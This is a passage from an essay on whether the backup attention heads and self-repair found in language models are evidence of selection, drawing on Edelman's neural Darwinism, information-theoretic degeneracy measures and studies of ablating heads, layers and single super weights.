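The crab's stomach rhythm, which Prinz, Bucher and Marder modelled in 2004, raises a different problem for the inference. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes a pacemaker group of three neurons that drives two types of follower neuron. Circuits with quite different settings can produce nearly the same rhythm.

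The differences can show up under stress. When Marder's group warmed the circuits of real animals, the rhythm stayed stable in some and broke down in others. The circuits therefore behaved alike in one condition and differently in another, as degeneracy requires, though these are whole circuits rather than parts of a single circuit.

Selection among animals could produce such variety if it preserved every setting that gave a good enough rhythm. But an individual neuron could also reach a working setting during its life through feedback, for example by making more channels when its average activity is too low and fewer when it is too high.

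In a much simplified example, a neuron's activity is the sum of the strengths of two types of channel, and its target is 10. One neuron starts with strengths of 2 and 4, which is 4 short, so it raises each by 2 to reach 4 and 6. Another starts with 7 and 1, which is 2 short, so it raises each by 1 to reach 8 and 2. Both neurons now have the right activity, with quite different channel strengths. If the first neuron then loses its first type of channel, the same feedback raises the second type from 6 towards 10. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes a similar possibility for the crab circuit, in which a neuron stops making one kind of potassium channel and the network moves to another setting with the same rhythm.

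Each of the two neurons used an error to adjust the one setting it had, without selecting among variants. This is instructive learning, much like gradient descent on the two weights in the earlier example. The neurons ended up with different settings because they started from different settings and many settings work. Such feedback could therefore produce degenerate solutions in a living cell, and even restore a function after a loss, without selection among variants during the cell's life.

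### Edelman's best reply

Edelman could reply that all of this happens in evolving populations. The neuron's feedback system and its target evolved by natural selection. Constructive neutral evolution needs selection to remove the individuals in which A no longer works, and robustness that arises as a by-product is usually a by-product of selection for something else. On this view, every route to degeneracy that biologists have found involves selection.

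This is a good defence of the claim that selection tends to produce degeneracy, but it gives much less support for inferring selection from degeneracy. Every organism has evolved, so biologists have no unevolved ones in which to check how often degeneracy appears without selection.

The reply also places selection earlier in the feature's history. If a neuron reaches its setting by feedback, natural selection explains why the neuron has feedback, but the feedback explains why it has that particular setting. Similarly, people whose brains evolved invented gradient descent, but nobody would conclude from this that a language model's attention heads are products of natural selection.

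## What does a selectionist explanation of a trained network predict?

If a language model's attention heads are products of selection, the selection has to happen during training. People mean different things when they say that training selects. In the strictest sense, training involves a population of variants that make altered copies of themselves. A weaker sense requires only a stock of different subnetworks, some of which training strengthens. In the loosest sense, training selects whenever it keeps structure because that structure lowers the error. Looser definitions are easier to show that training meets, but they predict less about what a trained network will contain.

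### Copying, strengthening and keeping

Fernando and colleagues take their strict, Darwinian standard from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Fire multiplies but doesn't meet the standard, because fires don't pass on their traits. A fire started by lightning burns the same way as one started by a match. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't meet the standard either, because each step overwrites the weights of a single network, so there are never two versions to compete. A company may train several models and build on the best one, but choosing among a few whole models wouldn't explain why a single model contains backup heads.

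The weaker version applies Edelman's idea of selectionist learning to subnetworks instead of groups of neurons. The repertoire is the enormous set of routes from input to output in an untrained network, and training works mainly by strengthening the routes that already push the output slightly in the right direction.

Philosophers disagree about whether selection without reproduction is enough to give a part a function. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, argues that it is, if the part's activity helped its bearer last longer than others in a population. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. Pebbles wearing away on a beach would mostly not count as a population, since a hard pebble's survival has little to do with its neighbours.

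Subnetworks seem to pass this test. In the earlier example of a network whose two weights had to add up to 1, the weights started at 0.2 and 0.3, and each grew by 0.1 in the first step. If the second weight had started at 0.7, the output would have been 0.9, and the first weight would have grown by only 0.02. One part's success leaves less error for the others to correct, so the parts affect each other's growth much as competitors do. But the test is rather easy to pass, because almost any two parts of a network affect each other somehow.

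Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, compare training with evolution more loosely. They describe both as blind fitting processes, which produce things that work without any understanding of why. In their comparison, natural selection corresponds to the objective function (the measure that training is meant to improve), the generations of evolution to the many examples a network learns from, and variation among organisms to variety in the training data. The last match is odd, because evolution selects among organisms that differ, while here the differences are in the data given to a single network. Hasson and colleagues don't need a repertoire of variant networks, though, because their main point is that a simple process, run for long enough on rich enough data, can produce a complicated solution that nobody designed. They mention Edelman only in passing, as a source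 for the idea that overproduction and selection may guide brain development.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra criticizes researchers who explain a finished model without looking at how it developed. Some structures might be vestiges of an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, and others might be side effects that the model never uses. She therefore takes a method from evolution and recommends tracing a model's development through checkpoints, the copies that researchers save during training. In her own work, text classifiers trained with different random seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently, and she and her coauthors had to check that one cluster wasn't just an earlier stage of another. Some runs did move to a better cluster, but others stayed stuck.

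This suggests that backup heads might instead be left over from an earlier way of doing the task. It is not a claim that training selects, and Saphra writes that gradient descent "is not literally biological evolution".

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, liken machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century combination of Darwin's theory with genetics. They argue that both describe slow, gradual improvement and neglect how internal structure forms. But they propose variation and selection inside a learning system as a principle for a new kind of AI, so they presumably don't think gradient descent already works that way.

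### Does selection need copying?

Edelman called his theory neural Darwinism, although groups of neurons don't copy themselves. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* attributes to Crick the objection that the theory has no equivalent of a replicator. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* adds that the process selectionists originally described has only one round of variation and selection, whereas evolution generates new variants in every round.

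Fernando and colleagues illustrate why copying matters with robots searching for the highest point in a mountain range. If the robots work separately, any robot that gets stuck on a low hill is wasted. Competition helps somewhat, because robots on higher ground can take a larger share of the available steps. With copying, they can also bring the other robots to join them, and the whole group can search upwards from there. Fernando and colleagues class Edelman's theory as competition without copying, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

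They also compared search methods on a simulated robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a rectangle in changing light. Each method had 8 million evaluations to find good control networks, and a perfect score was 1. Random networks averaged 0.02. Methods that improved one network at a time, with many random restarts, averaged between 0.03 and 0.15. A population with competition but no copying averaged 0.38, and the same method with copying found a perfect solution on every run.

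In 1993, Edelman replied to Crick and other critics that they had misunderstood selection. He wrote that selection by experience results from "differential amplification" of populations of synapses, whereas natural selection results from differential reproduction. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* defends him similarly, arguing that the theory needs only a repertoire to choose from.

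Edelman was right that selection doesn't need copying, but the robot results suggest that selection without copying searches poorly when good solutions are rare. Ordinary training succeeds without copying, presumably because it uses a gradient, which none of those methods did. So even if training does select among subnetworks, much of its success must still come from the gradient.

Another of Crick's objections is a bigger problem for the selectionist explanation. In Edelman's simulation of the part of the cortex that handles touch, a confused mass of connections turned into fairly distinct groups. Crick thought the groups barely existed at the start, so the change was too extreme to count as selection, and he suggested calling it "group formation" instead. Attention heads also start out random. If a head that now fetches names from earlier in the text did nothing of the kind before training,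 it seems more accurate to say that training formed it than that training selected it.

Fernando and colleagues partly accept this complaint, but reply that selection among groups can begin once the groups have formed. In principle, Price's equation could be used to measure how much selection occurred, by separating the strengthening of heads that already performed the function from changes within heads. Fernando and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody had done this analysis even for simulated synapses and neuron groups.

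### Credit assignment

Edelman and Gally's by-product argument assumes that natural selection can't assign responsibility to individual parts, but backpropagation computes a separate slope for every weight. GPT-2, a 2019 language model that Hasson and colleagues use as an example, has over 1.5 billion weights, so one backward pass gives that many slopes. Testing a hundred mutated copies of GPT-2 would give only a hundred error values, and these wouldn't show which changes in the best copy had helped.

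The by-product argument, as Edelman and Gally stated it, therefore doesn't apply to gradient descent on any of the three versions. Edelman would probably have agreed that backpropagation is a different kind of process. In his 1993 paper, he distinguished the two-way signalling between groups in his theory from feedback, which "is concerned with error correction and defined inputs and outputs", a description that fits backpropagation well.

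Part of the argument may hold even without its premise about credit. A slope only measures the effect of changing one weight slightly while the others stay the same, so it doesn't show whether the model needs a whole head. If two heads both support an answer that the model already gets right, the slopes for both may be close to zero, and training would then do little to remove either. The overlap would persist because it was harmless, like gene B's side effect in the earlier enzyme example. But this would mean that instructive learning can also leave overlap behind, so the overlap wouldn't be evidence of selection.

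The contrast between one score and many slopes is also less sharp than it looks. Fernando and colleagues describe work by Loewenstein on learning rules in which synapses share a single reward, R. In one such rule, a synapse changes in proportion to

R × (N − average N)

where N is some measure of neural activity. If activity happened to be above average when a reward arrived, the synapse gets stronger. Many of these changes are undeserved, but over many trials the accidents cancel out, leaving the covariance between activity and reward. Loewenstein showed that the resulting behaviour follows the same equation as competing types in an evolving population. Seung, who proposed a similar rule, called it a form of gradient ascent. So the same learning rule can be selection in Price's broad sense and also, on average, follow a gradient. Backpropagation differs mainly in getting the slopes directly,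 without having to estimate them from many noisy trials.

The argument that selection needs a varied and overlapping stock to begin with could still apply to gradient descent, but only on the selectionist version. The Darwinian version requires a population of networks, which gradient descent doesn't have, and the loose version doesn't require a prior stock. On the selectionist version, the calculation for antibodies also applies to attention heads. If a random head has a 1% chance of being a usable starting point for some job, a model with 400 heads will have four usable ones on average and a 1.8% chance of having none.

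Gradient descent can also amplify such a stock. If a route through a network multiplies its input by two weights, the slope of the error with respect to each weight is proportional to the other weight, so strong routes grow faster than weak ones. For an input of 1, a route with two weights of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the output, and a route with two weights of 0.2 contributes 0.04. If the slope of the error with respect to the output is −1 and the step size is 0.5, one step raises the weights to 0.15 on the first route and 0.3 on the second. The contributions become 0.0225 and 0.09. Both have grown by a factor of 2.25, so each route gained in proportion to what it already had, as a breeding population does. A more useful route would have steeper slopes and grow by a larger factor.

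In this example, gradient descent instructs every weight and still amplifies some routes more than others, so instruction at the level of weights doesn't rule out selection at the level of subnetworks. But gradient descent can also reshape a head that started out useless, whereas an antigen can't reshape an antibody. The more gradient descent reshapes heads, the less it depends on useful ones being present at the start, and the less the prerequisite argument applies.

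### How far self-repair moves the odds

Engineers know that they trained the network with gradient descent, so the serious rivals are two accounts of what gradient descent does. On the selectionist account, it mostly strengthens subnetworks that already existed, whereas on the non-selective account, it mostly reshapes parts until they fit the task. By Bayes' theorem, a finding multiplies the odds in favor of the selectionist account by the ratio of the finding's probability under that account to its probability under the other.

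Suppose self-repair has a probability of 0.9 under selection and 0.8 under the non-selective account. Finding self-repair would then raise the probability of selection from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, and from 10% to only about 11%. Failing to find it would have been more informative. That result has a probability of 0.1 under selection and 0.2 under the other account, so it would have lowered the probability of selection from 50% to 33%.

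Repeating the finding in more models doesn't help much either. Starting from even odds, it would take 19 independent findings of this strength to bring the probability of selection above 90%. Findings from language models with similar designs, similar training data and the same training method are far from independent.

The 0.9 and 0.8 are invented, but there are good reasons not to make the second number small. Hasson and colleagues say that large networks spread each feature of the world over many units, and that each unit helps represent many features. They list robustness as one benefit, and their explanation doesn't involve a prior repertoire. Self-repair is also easier to produce than degeneracy, because it includes cases in which a head merely stops suppressing an answer.

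### Predictions that would separate the accounts

To separate the accounts, researchers need findings that are likely under one and unlikely under the other. One candidate is variation among attention heads that can do the same job. If training strengthens whatever happened to work, these heads should do the job differently because they started out different. Researchers could test this by comparing which earlier words the heads attend to and what they add to the residual stream. Near-copies would count against the selectionist account, though they might fit a Darwinian process in which parts duplicated themselves, like genes.

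Finding unlike parts would be weaker evidence for selection, because gradient descent starts from random weights on either account, and reshaping might leave many of the differences in place. If the probability of unlike parts is 0.9 under selection and 0.6 under reshaping, finding them raises the probability of selection from 50% to 60%.

The selectionist explanation also predicts that heads with overlapping functions will have different roles in other contexts. Training may have strengthened a head for one job and left it able to cover for another head by accident, so it should have work of its own on other kinds of text. Researchers could test this by ablating each head on many kinds of text and checking whether the damage differs. A backup head that did nothing on any kind of text until another head failed would look more like a dedicated spare. But Hasson and colleagues' view that each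 unit represents many features would also predict several roles, without any selection among subnetworks.

Checkpoints offer a more direct test, because a selectionist explanation requires useful variants to exist before training strengthens them. It predicts that researchers could often identify early which heads will come to perform a function, because those heads already perform it slightly better than the rest. Showing that the starting weights determine which head performs the function isn't enough, because heads of the same design in the same layer differ at the start only in their random weights, so those weights must determine it on any account. If early performance didn't predict which heads later performed the function, and the heads' behaviour changed beyond recognition, Crick's term "formation" would fit better.

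If Edelman and Gally are right that degeneracy arises because selection can't assign credit to individual parts, then networks that evolve by mutation and copying should contain more of it than networks trained by gradient descent. They should have more overlapping parts that differ in structure, and more of those parts should have different roles in other contexts. A fair test would compare networks that are the same size and do the task equally well, because spare capacity may increase overlap whatever the training method. Such experiments could also replace the invented probabilities with measured ones, at least for Darwinian selection.

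## How can degeneracy and redundancy be measured in a network?

Researchers measure overlap between the parts of a network in two main ways. They can calculate how much information different groups of parts carry about the output, or they can remove some parts and record how the output changes, which is called ablation. Edelman helped invent the information measures, which match his idea of degeneracy more closely than ablation does. But nobody can compute them in full for a large language model, so most of the evidence on language models comes from ablation.

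### Mutual information and redundancy

Entropy measures uncertainty, usually in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the results of two separate tosses have 2 bits between them. The mutual information between a part X and an output O is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O)

H(X) and H(O) are the entropies of X and O, and H(X, O) is the entropy of the two together. If X is a fair coin toss and O always matches it, all three entropies are 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If O is a separate toss, H(X, O) is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero.

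In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman used mutual information to define redundancy and degeneracy. Redundancy is the sum of what each part reveals about the output by itself, minus what all n parts reveal together:

R = MI(X1; O) + … + MI(Xn; O) − MI(all parts; O)

Two parts have a redundancy of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit if they carry the same fair bit to the output, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits if they carry different ones.

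R can also be negative. Suppose the output only shows whether two coin tosses differ. Neither toss reveals anything about the output by itself, but together they determine it, so R is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, therefore warn that R is redundancy minus this kind of synergy. A network with one copied bit and one such pair would score zero despite having a spare copy. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, make the more practical objection that R is a single number and doesn't identify the redundant parts.

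### The degeneracy formula

Networks with the same redundancy can differ in how much information they lose when a part is removed. Suppose an output records three coin tosses, A, B and C, and a network has four parts to carry them. A "copy network" carries A twice, and B and C once each. A "check-bit network" carries A, B and C once each, and its fourth part carries a check bit that shows whether the number of heads is odd. Both have a redundancy of 4 − 3 = 1 bit. If the copy network loses the part that carries B, it loses the result of that toss. The check-bit network can lose any one part without losing information, because the other three determine what the missing part carried.

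Looking at parts one at a time, or all at once, doesn't reveal the difference, but looking at groups of intermediate size does. Any three parts of the check-bit network reveal all 3 bits, while three parts of the copy network reveal 2.5 bits on average. The 1999 measure of degeneracy therefore includes groups of every size k:

D = the sum, for k = 1 to n, of [average MI(k parts; O) − (k/n) × MI(all parts; O)]

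The average is over all groups of k parts. The second term is the information a group would provide if information rose in proportion to group size. Degeneracy is high when typical groups provide much more than that. The copy network scores about 0.83 and the check-bit network scores 1.5, while a network of three parts that carry one toss each scores zero.

A value of D is hard to interpret on its own. Four exact copies of a single toss also score 1.5, with a redundancy of 3. Paclet and Duprat write that in a fully redundant system the overlap within small groups cancels the overlap of the whole, leaving no degeneracy. That can't be quite right, because a single part has nothing to overlap with, so the k = 1 term is positive in any network with positive redundancy. It is safer to compare networks with the same redundancy and total information, such as the copy and check-bit networks.

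### Why the measure needs noise

Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show what causes what. As Paclet and Duprat explain, a group of neurons might share information with a muscle because the neurons drive the muscle, because the muscle sends signals back, or because something else drives both.

To measure how much a group of units affects a network's output, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman injected independent random noise into each unit of the group, then calculated the mutual information between the group and the output from the resulting activity. Because the noise starts in the group, the output can carry information about the noise only if the group affects the output.

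They then compared simulated neural networks with different connections. When the units were unconnected, information rose in proportion to group size and degeneracy was zero. When every unit was connected to every other, the units overlapped heavily but degeneracy was low, because they all affected the output in the same way. Degeneracy was high when units overlapped but also had effects of their own. Whitacre adds that raising degeneracy in these models always greatly increased complexity, which was low both when neurons fired independently and when they fired almost in unison.

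Those were small models built to illustrate the idea. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, applied the measure to networks of ten on/off nodes with randomly chosen logical rules, using five nodes as the output. At first, cutting connections seemed to increase degeneracy, which makes little sense. They suspected that isolated nodes were the cause, because these stay at a constant value, which the measure can't distinguish from robustness. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, degeneracy fell with each cut in connections, as it should. Some networks still had negative values, which have no clear biological meaning.

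### The cost of computing it

The formula includes every possible group of parts, and the number of groups doubles with each extra part. Albert and colleagues point out that a network of 100 nodes has about 10^30 groups. A language model with 400 attention heads would have about 10^120.

Estimating the entropies is just as hard. When Kocaoglu and Alexander simulated 100 nodes, their entropy estimates stopped rising once noise entered more than about 20 nodes. A hundred on/off nodes have about 10^30 possible states, so visiting each state once would take that many time steps, and they used 1,000. An attention head has many more possible states than an on/off node, because its output is a long list of numbers.

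Researchers can sample some of the groups, or merge parts into a few larger blocks. But merging changes the measured values. If we treat the two copies of A in the copy network as one part, the network's redundancy falls from 1 to 0 and its degeneracy from 0.83 to 0, although the network itself has not changed. Paclet and Duprat accept this and suggest comparing results from several groupings.

Albert and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring wiring instead of activity. Their score is the fraction of connections one could remove without cutting off any node's influence on another. For example, if B inhibits A directly, and also activates C, which inhibits A, the direct connection is dispensable. This works for networks with thousands of nodes, but it would be little use for a transformer. Designers fix a transformer's wiring before training, so the score would be the same before and after.

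### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Ablation measures are much cheaper, because a researcher only has to run the model with and without a part. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda calculate an attention head's direct effect by multiplying its output by the row of the model's final matrix that belongs to the correct next token. For the total effect, they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measure the change in the logit. They then calculate self-repair:

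self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output with its output on unrelated text lowers that logit by only 0.2. The replacement usually adds almost nothing to the logit, so the head's direct effect changes by about −0.5. Self-repair is then about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits, or 60% of the original direct effect.

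Self-repair can be negative whether later parts add to the effect of removing a head or offset it. If a head normally raises the logit by 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage because later parts did worse without the head. But if a head normally lowers the logit by 0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3 even though later parts undid 60% of the expected rise.

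Self-repair also combines the effects of everything after the head, including changes in normalization. To separate these effects, researchers have to measure how each later component's contribution changed.

### Interactions between parts

As with double gene knockouts, removing two parts together provides information that removing them separately can't. Let E(A) be the fall in the logit after removing A, E(B) the fall after removing B, and E(A, B) the fall after removing both. The interaction is the joint effect minus the separate effects:

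I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

Some invented cases show what different relationships look like.

| Relationship | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 1, independently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A adds 1; B adds 1 only if A is missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A adds 2; B subtracts half of whatever A adds | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B add 1 together, and nothing separately | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

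If B is a dormant backup, as in the second row, removing either part alone leaves the logit unchanged, so a ranking by single ablations would put both at the bottom. A's direct effect of 1 would show that something had compensated for its loss, but B's direct effect and single-ablation score would both be zero.

A positive interaction can also occur without a backup. In the third row, B is a counterweight that never takes over A's function, yet the interaction is again 1. Removing B alone distinguishes the two cases, because the logit rises if B is a counterweight and stays the same if B is a dormant backup.

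Testing pairs can also miss backups. If A has two backups and either is enough, the logit falls only when all three are removed. A model with 400 heads has 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million groups of three, so researchers have to choose which to test. Kocaoglu and Alexander encountered a similar problem with the information measure, which can detect that two structures share a function only when one of them is disturbed. In their ten-node networks, the measure was highest when noise entered about half of the nodes.

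### Three meanings of degeneracy

All of these measures describe parts within one network, as Edelman's claim did. Neural network researchers also use "degeneracy" in two other senses.

Solution degeneracy refers to differences among separately trained networks that perform the same task. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step while carrying an internal state forward. The networks learned to remember the latest signal on several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate a wave of a requested frequency, or track a position from speed and direction. For each task, they trained 50 networks from different random weights and stopped training at a similar error. They repeated this while varying the task, the network's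 size and how it learned.

They compared the networks at three levels. For behaviour, they measured the spread of the networks' errors on sequences longer than those used in training, usually twice as long. For activity, they compared how the internal states of each pair of networks changed over time. For weights, they measured the distance between each pair of weight matrices, after reordering the units to match as closely as possible. The table shows how four changes affected the differences among networks.

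| Change | Activity | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| More feature learning | smaller | larger | larger |
| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal features, as opposed to using the random ones it started with. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks caused more feature learning and moved the weights further from their starting values, which probably helps explain why the final weights were further apart. Making a network wider usually reduces feature learning, which can make activity differ more, so they held feature learning constant when they varied network size.

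So there is no single answer to whether harder tasks make networks more or less degenerate, even in this one sense.

Solution degeneracy is easy to confuse with Edelman's kind, which requires a single network to have several ways of performing a task. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on the same task could produce the same result with different internal structures. It cited Edelman and Gally and concluded that "the trained network exhibits degeneracy", but its evidence was a comparison between training runs, which shows only that the task has several solutions.

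In September 2026 Paclet and Duprat objected more generally that distances between weights or activity show only how widely solutions are spread, not whether the solutions have distinct effects when conditions change. They accept that the behavioural measure of Huang and colleagues addresses this by testing networks in a condition they weren't trained for. That seems right, though the test is rather coarse, because two networks can make completely different mistakes on long sequences and still have the same average error.

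The remaining sense comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient. It is d/2 for an ordinary model with d weights and lower for a degenerate one.

In the earlier network, any pair of weights on the line a + b = 1 has zero error, and the pairs with a squared error below some limit form a strip around that line. Cutting the limit to a quarter halves the strip's width and therefore its area. If each weight had its own target instead, the acceptable pairs would form a disc, and the same cut would reduce its area to a quarter. In both cases, the area is proportional to the error limit raised to a power called the learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. *A Basin-Selection Perspective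 on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls twice this number the effective dimension, so the network with two weights and one constraint has an effective dimension of 1.

This sense of degeneracy is almost the opposite of Edelman's. As Paclet and Duprat point out, weight settings that compute the same function on every input can never behave differently, whereas parts that are degenerate in Edelman's sense must behave differently in some situations. The two senses are more similar if we consider only some of the data. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) proposes that large models have additional degenerate directions on any particular subset of their training data. A change to the weights might then have no effect on one kind of text but cause errors on another.

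### One network, several circuits

Counting overlapping parts also requires deciding what the parts are. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a subnetwork that reproduces some behaviour of the full model by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such circuits are unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was so small that they could check every possible circuit.

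Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers without error. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations, in which the same neurons stood for different logical steps. The researchers then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, each in more than one place.

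These circuits aren't necessarily separate backups, because two of them may share most of their neurons, so that losing one neuron disables both. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can more easily get a perfect score by chance than it could on real text. But Méloux and colleagues show that a network needn't have one correct division into working parts, and any count of its degenerate parts depends on the division. Attention heads are a convenient unit because designers build them as separate blocks, but training may spread one function over several heads or put several functions in one.

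### Three tests for degeneracy

Once researchers have chosen the parts, they can test whether two of them are degenerate in Edelman's sense, which has three requirements.

Requiring two parts to differ in structure is too easy a test if taken literally, because no two attention heads have exactly the same weights. Different weights can also compute the same thing. For example, doubling the matrix a head reads with and halving the one it writes with leaves its output unchanged. It is better to compare what the heads compute, such as where they attend and what they write. In *Notes on Degeneracy and Robustness*, a paper on communication networks, Dey and Marchetti (2025) require the difference between two parts to exceed a chosen threshold. Their degeneracy score counts the pairs of sufficiently different parts that can perform the same function, without checking what else the parts do.

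To show that two parts of a network, A and B, share a function, researchers need to show that each can perform it on the same kind of input. If A and B are backups for each other, removing both should do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Researchers should also check that B's contribution rises when A is removed, to rule out the possibility that B works against A.

The same two parts should also have different effects on some other kind of input. For example, removing either A or B might be harmless on text about people's names, but on computer code, removing A might lower the right answer's logit by 0.6 while removing B has no effect. Without such a difference, the parts might be redundant even if their weights are very different.

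Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Surgeons once thought that cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, had no effect on behaviour, but in the 1960s, tests of each half separately revealed clear deficits. Paclet and Duprat also describe an experiment on a rhythm in the crab's stomach that experimenters can start in two ways, using different neurons. A hormone affected the two versions differently, but a signal from a sensory neuron affected them in much the same way. Had the experimenters tried only the sensory signal, they would have seen no sign that the mechanisms differed.

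Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see differences between two heads that do the same job everywhere. If they compare the heads on 100 kinds of text and accept any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, they should expect to find about five. They should therefore check any difference they find on fresh text.

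## What happens when parts of a language model are removed?

A language model can often lose attention heads or even whole layers and still answer most questions correctly. The missing part may have contributed little to its performance on the test, so, as with harmless gene knockouts, this doesn't show that anything compensated for the loss. To detect compensation, researchers also have to measure how the surviving parts change. They have done this in detail for only a few tasks, where the surviving parts compensated for much of the loss but not all of it.

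### Removing heads and layers

Before language models became large, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) showed that a large percentage of attention heads could be removed from trained models without much effect on performance. The models included translation systems and BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole layers, each with all of its attention heads and its MLP. They tested seven open models with between 2.7 billion and 70 billion weights. To choose which layers to remove, they measured the angle between the residual stream entering a block of consecutive layers, x, and the stream leaving it, y:

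d = arccos(x · y / (|x| |y|)) / π

The distance d is 0 if x and y point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues averaged this distance over many texts, removed the block with the smallest average, and joined the layers on either side. They could then "heal" the model with a little further training.

Llama-2-70B could lose roughly half of its 80 layers before its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions collapsed. Accuracy stayed almost level as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after removing 45–55% of layers from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. Extra training after the removal, called healing, delayed the fall only slightly, so most of the tolerance was there before that training.

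But multiple-choice accuracy can hide a lot of damage. If the right option leads the next best by 3 logits, damage can cut the lead to 1 without changing the answer. By contrast, the models' loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with each layer removed, even after healing. Any amount of pruning also made models worse at mathematical word problems and at choosing a sensible ending for a short passage.

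*PIP* (2025), which proposes another way to choose layers for pruning, reports how pruning changes perplexity in OPT, an older family of open models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. Removing 12.5% of OPT-2.7B raises its perplexity from 15.2 to 19.5, and removing 31.2% raises it to 44.6. Removing 29.2% of the smaller OPT-1.3B raises its perplexity from 16.9 to 98.9. Gromov and colleagues likewise found that larger, deeper models usually tolerated more pruning.

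These results can be explained without assuming that the remaining layers compensated for the removed ones. Gromov and colleagues chose layers that barely changed the residual stream, so the layers after them received almost the same input as before. Whether a layer seems dispensable also depends on the test, as it does with yeast genes, because the models did need these layers for mathematics.

More recent work supports this reading. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's computation changed. Nearly all layers mattered for predicting the current token, but layers in the second half of the model depended very little on each other. The study also compared separately trained shallow and deep models, and concluded that the deeper models mostly spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

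*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, regardless of training method or task difficulty, but its measures were somewhat unstable. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarizes one proposed cause, a common form of normalization that makes deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged.

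A layer that hardly responds to another layer's output can't do much to compensate when that other layer is removed. The model may instead keep working because each late layer makes a small, fairly separate contribution, so removing one takes away only a small share of the total.

### Weights that a model can't lose

A model that tolerates the loss of whole layers may still depend on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to about 1,200. When they instead kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, average accuracy was still 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.1.

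Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the critical weight, which the researchers called a super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%.

The super weight is in the MLP of an early layer, where it multiplies an already large number and adds the enormous result to the residual stream. Later layers can't overwrite the stream, and in practice the number stays there through the rest of the model, at the same position and size whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight reduced this number by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the number, average accuracy recovered to about 50%. This was only 42% of the accuracy lost, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

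These results are compatible with Edelman and Gally's account, because degenerate systems can have indispensable parts, as yeast has essential genes. But they show that a model's tolerance of one loss is a poor guide to its tolerance of another. It is also debatable whether a super weight is a part with a function in the way that a head that copies names is. A super weight supplies a nearly constant value that every later layer received throughout training. Removing it may be more like changing a machine's supply voltage than taking out one of its components.

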